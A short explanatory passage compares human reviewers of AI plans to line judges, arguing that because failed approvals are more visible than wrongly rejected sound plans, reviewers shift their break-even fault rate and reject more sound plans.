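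Like line judges, reviewers of AI plans make two kinds of mistake that differ in how visible they are, although line judges make quick perceptual decisions and don't read anything. Colleagues often find out when an approved plan fails, but they usually don't notice when a sound plan is rejected. Suppose the embarrassment of a public failure adds 60 to the reviewer's loss of 90. The reviewer's break-even fault rate then falls from 10% to about 6%, and they reject more sound plans without reading any more closely.
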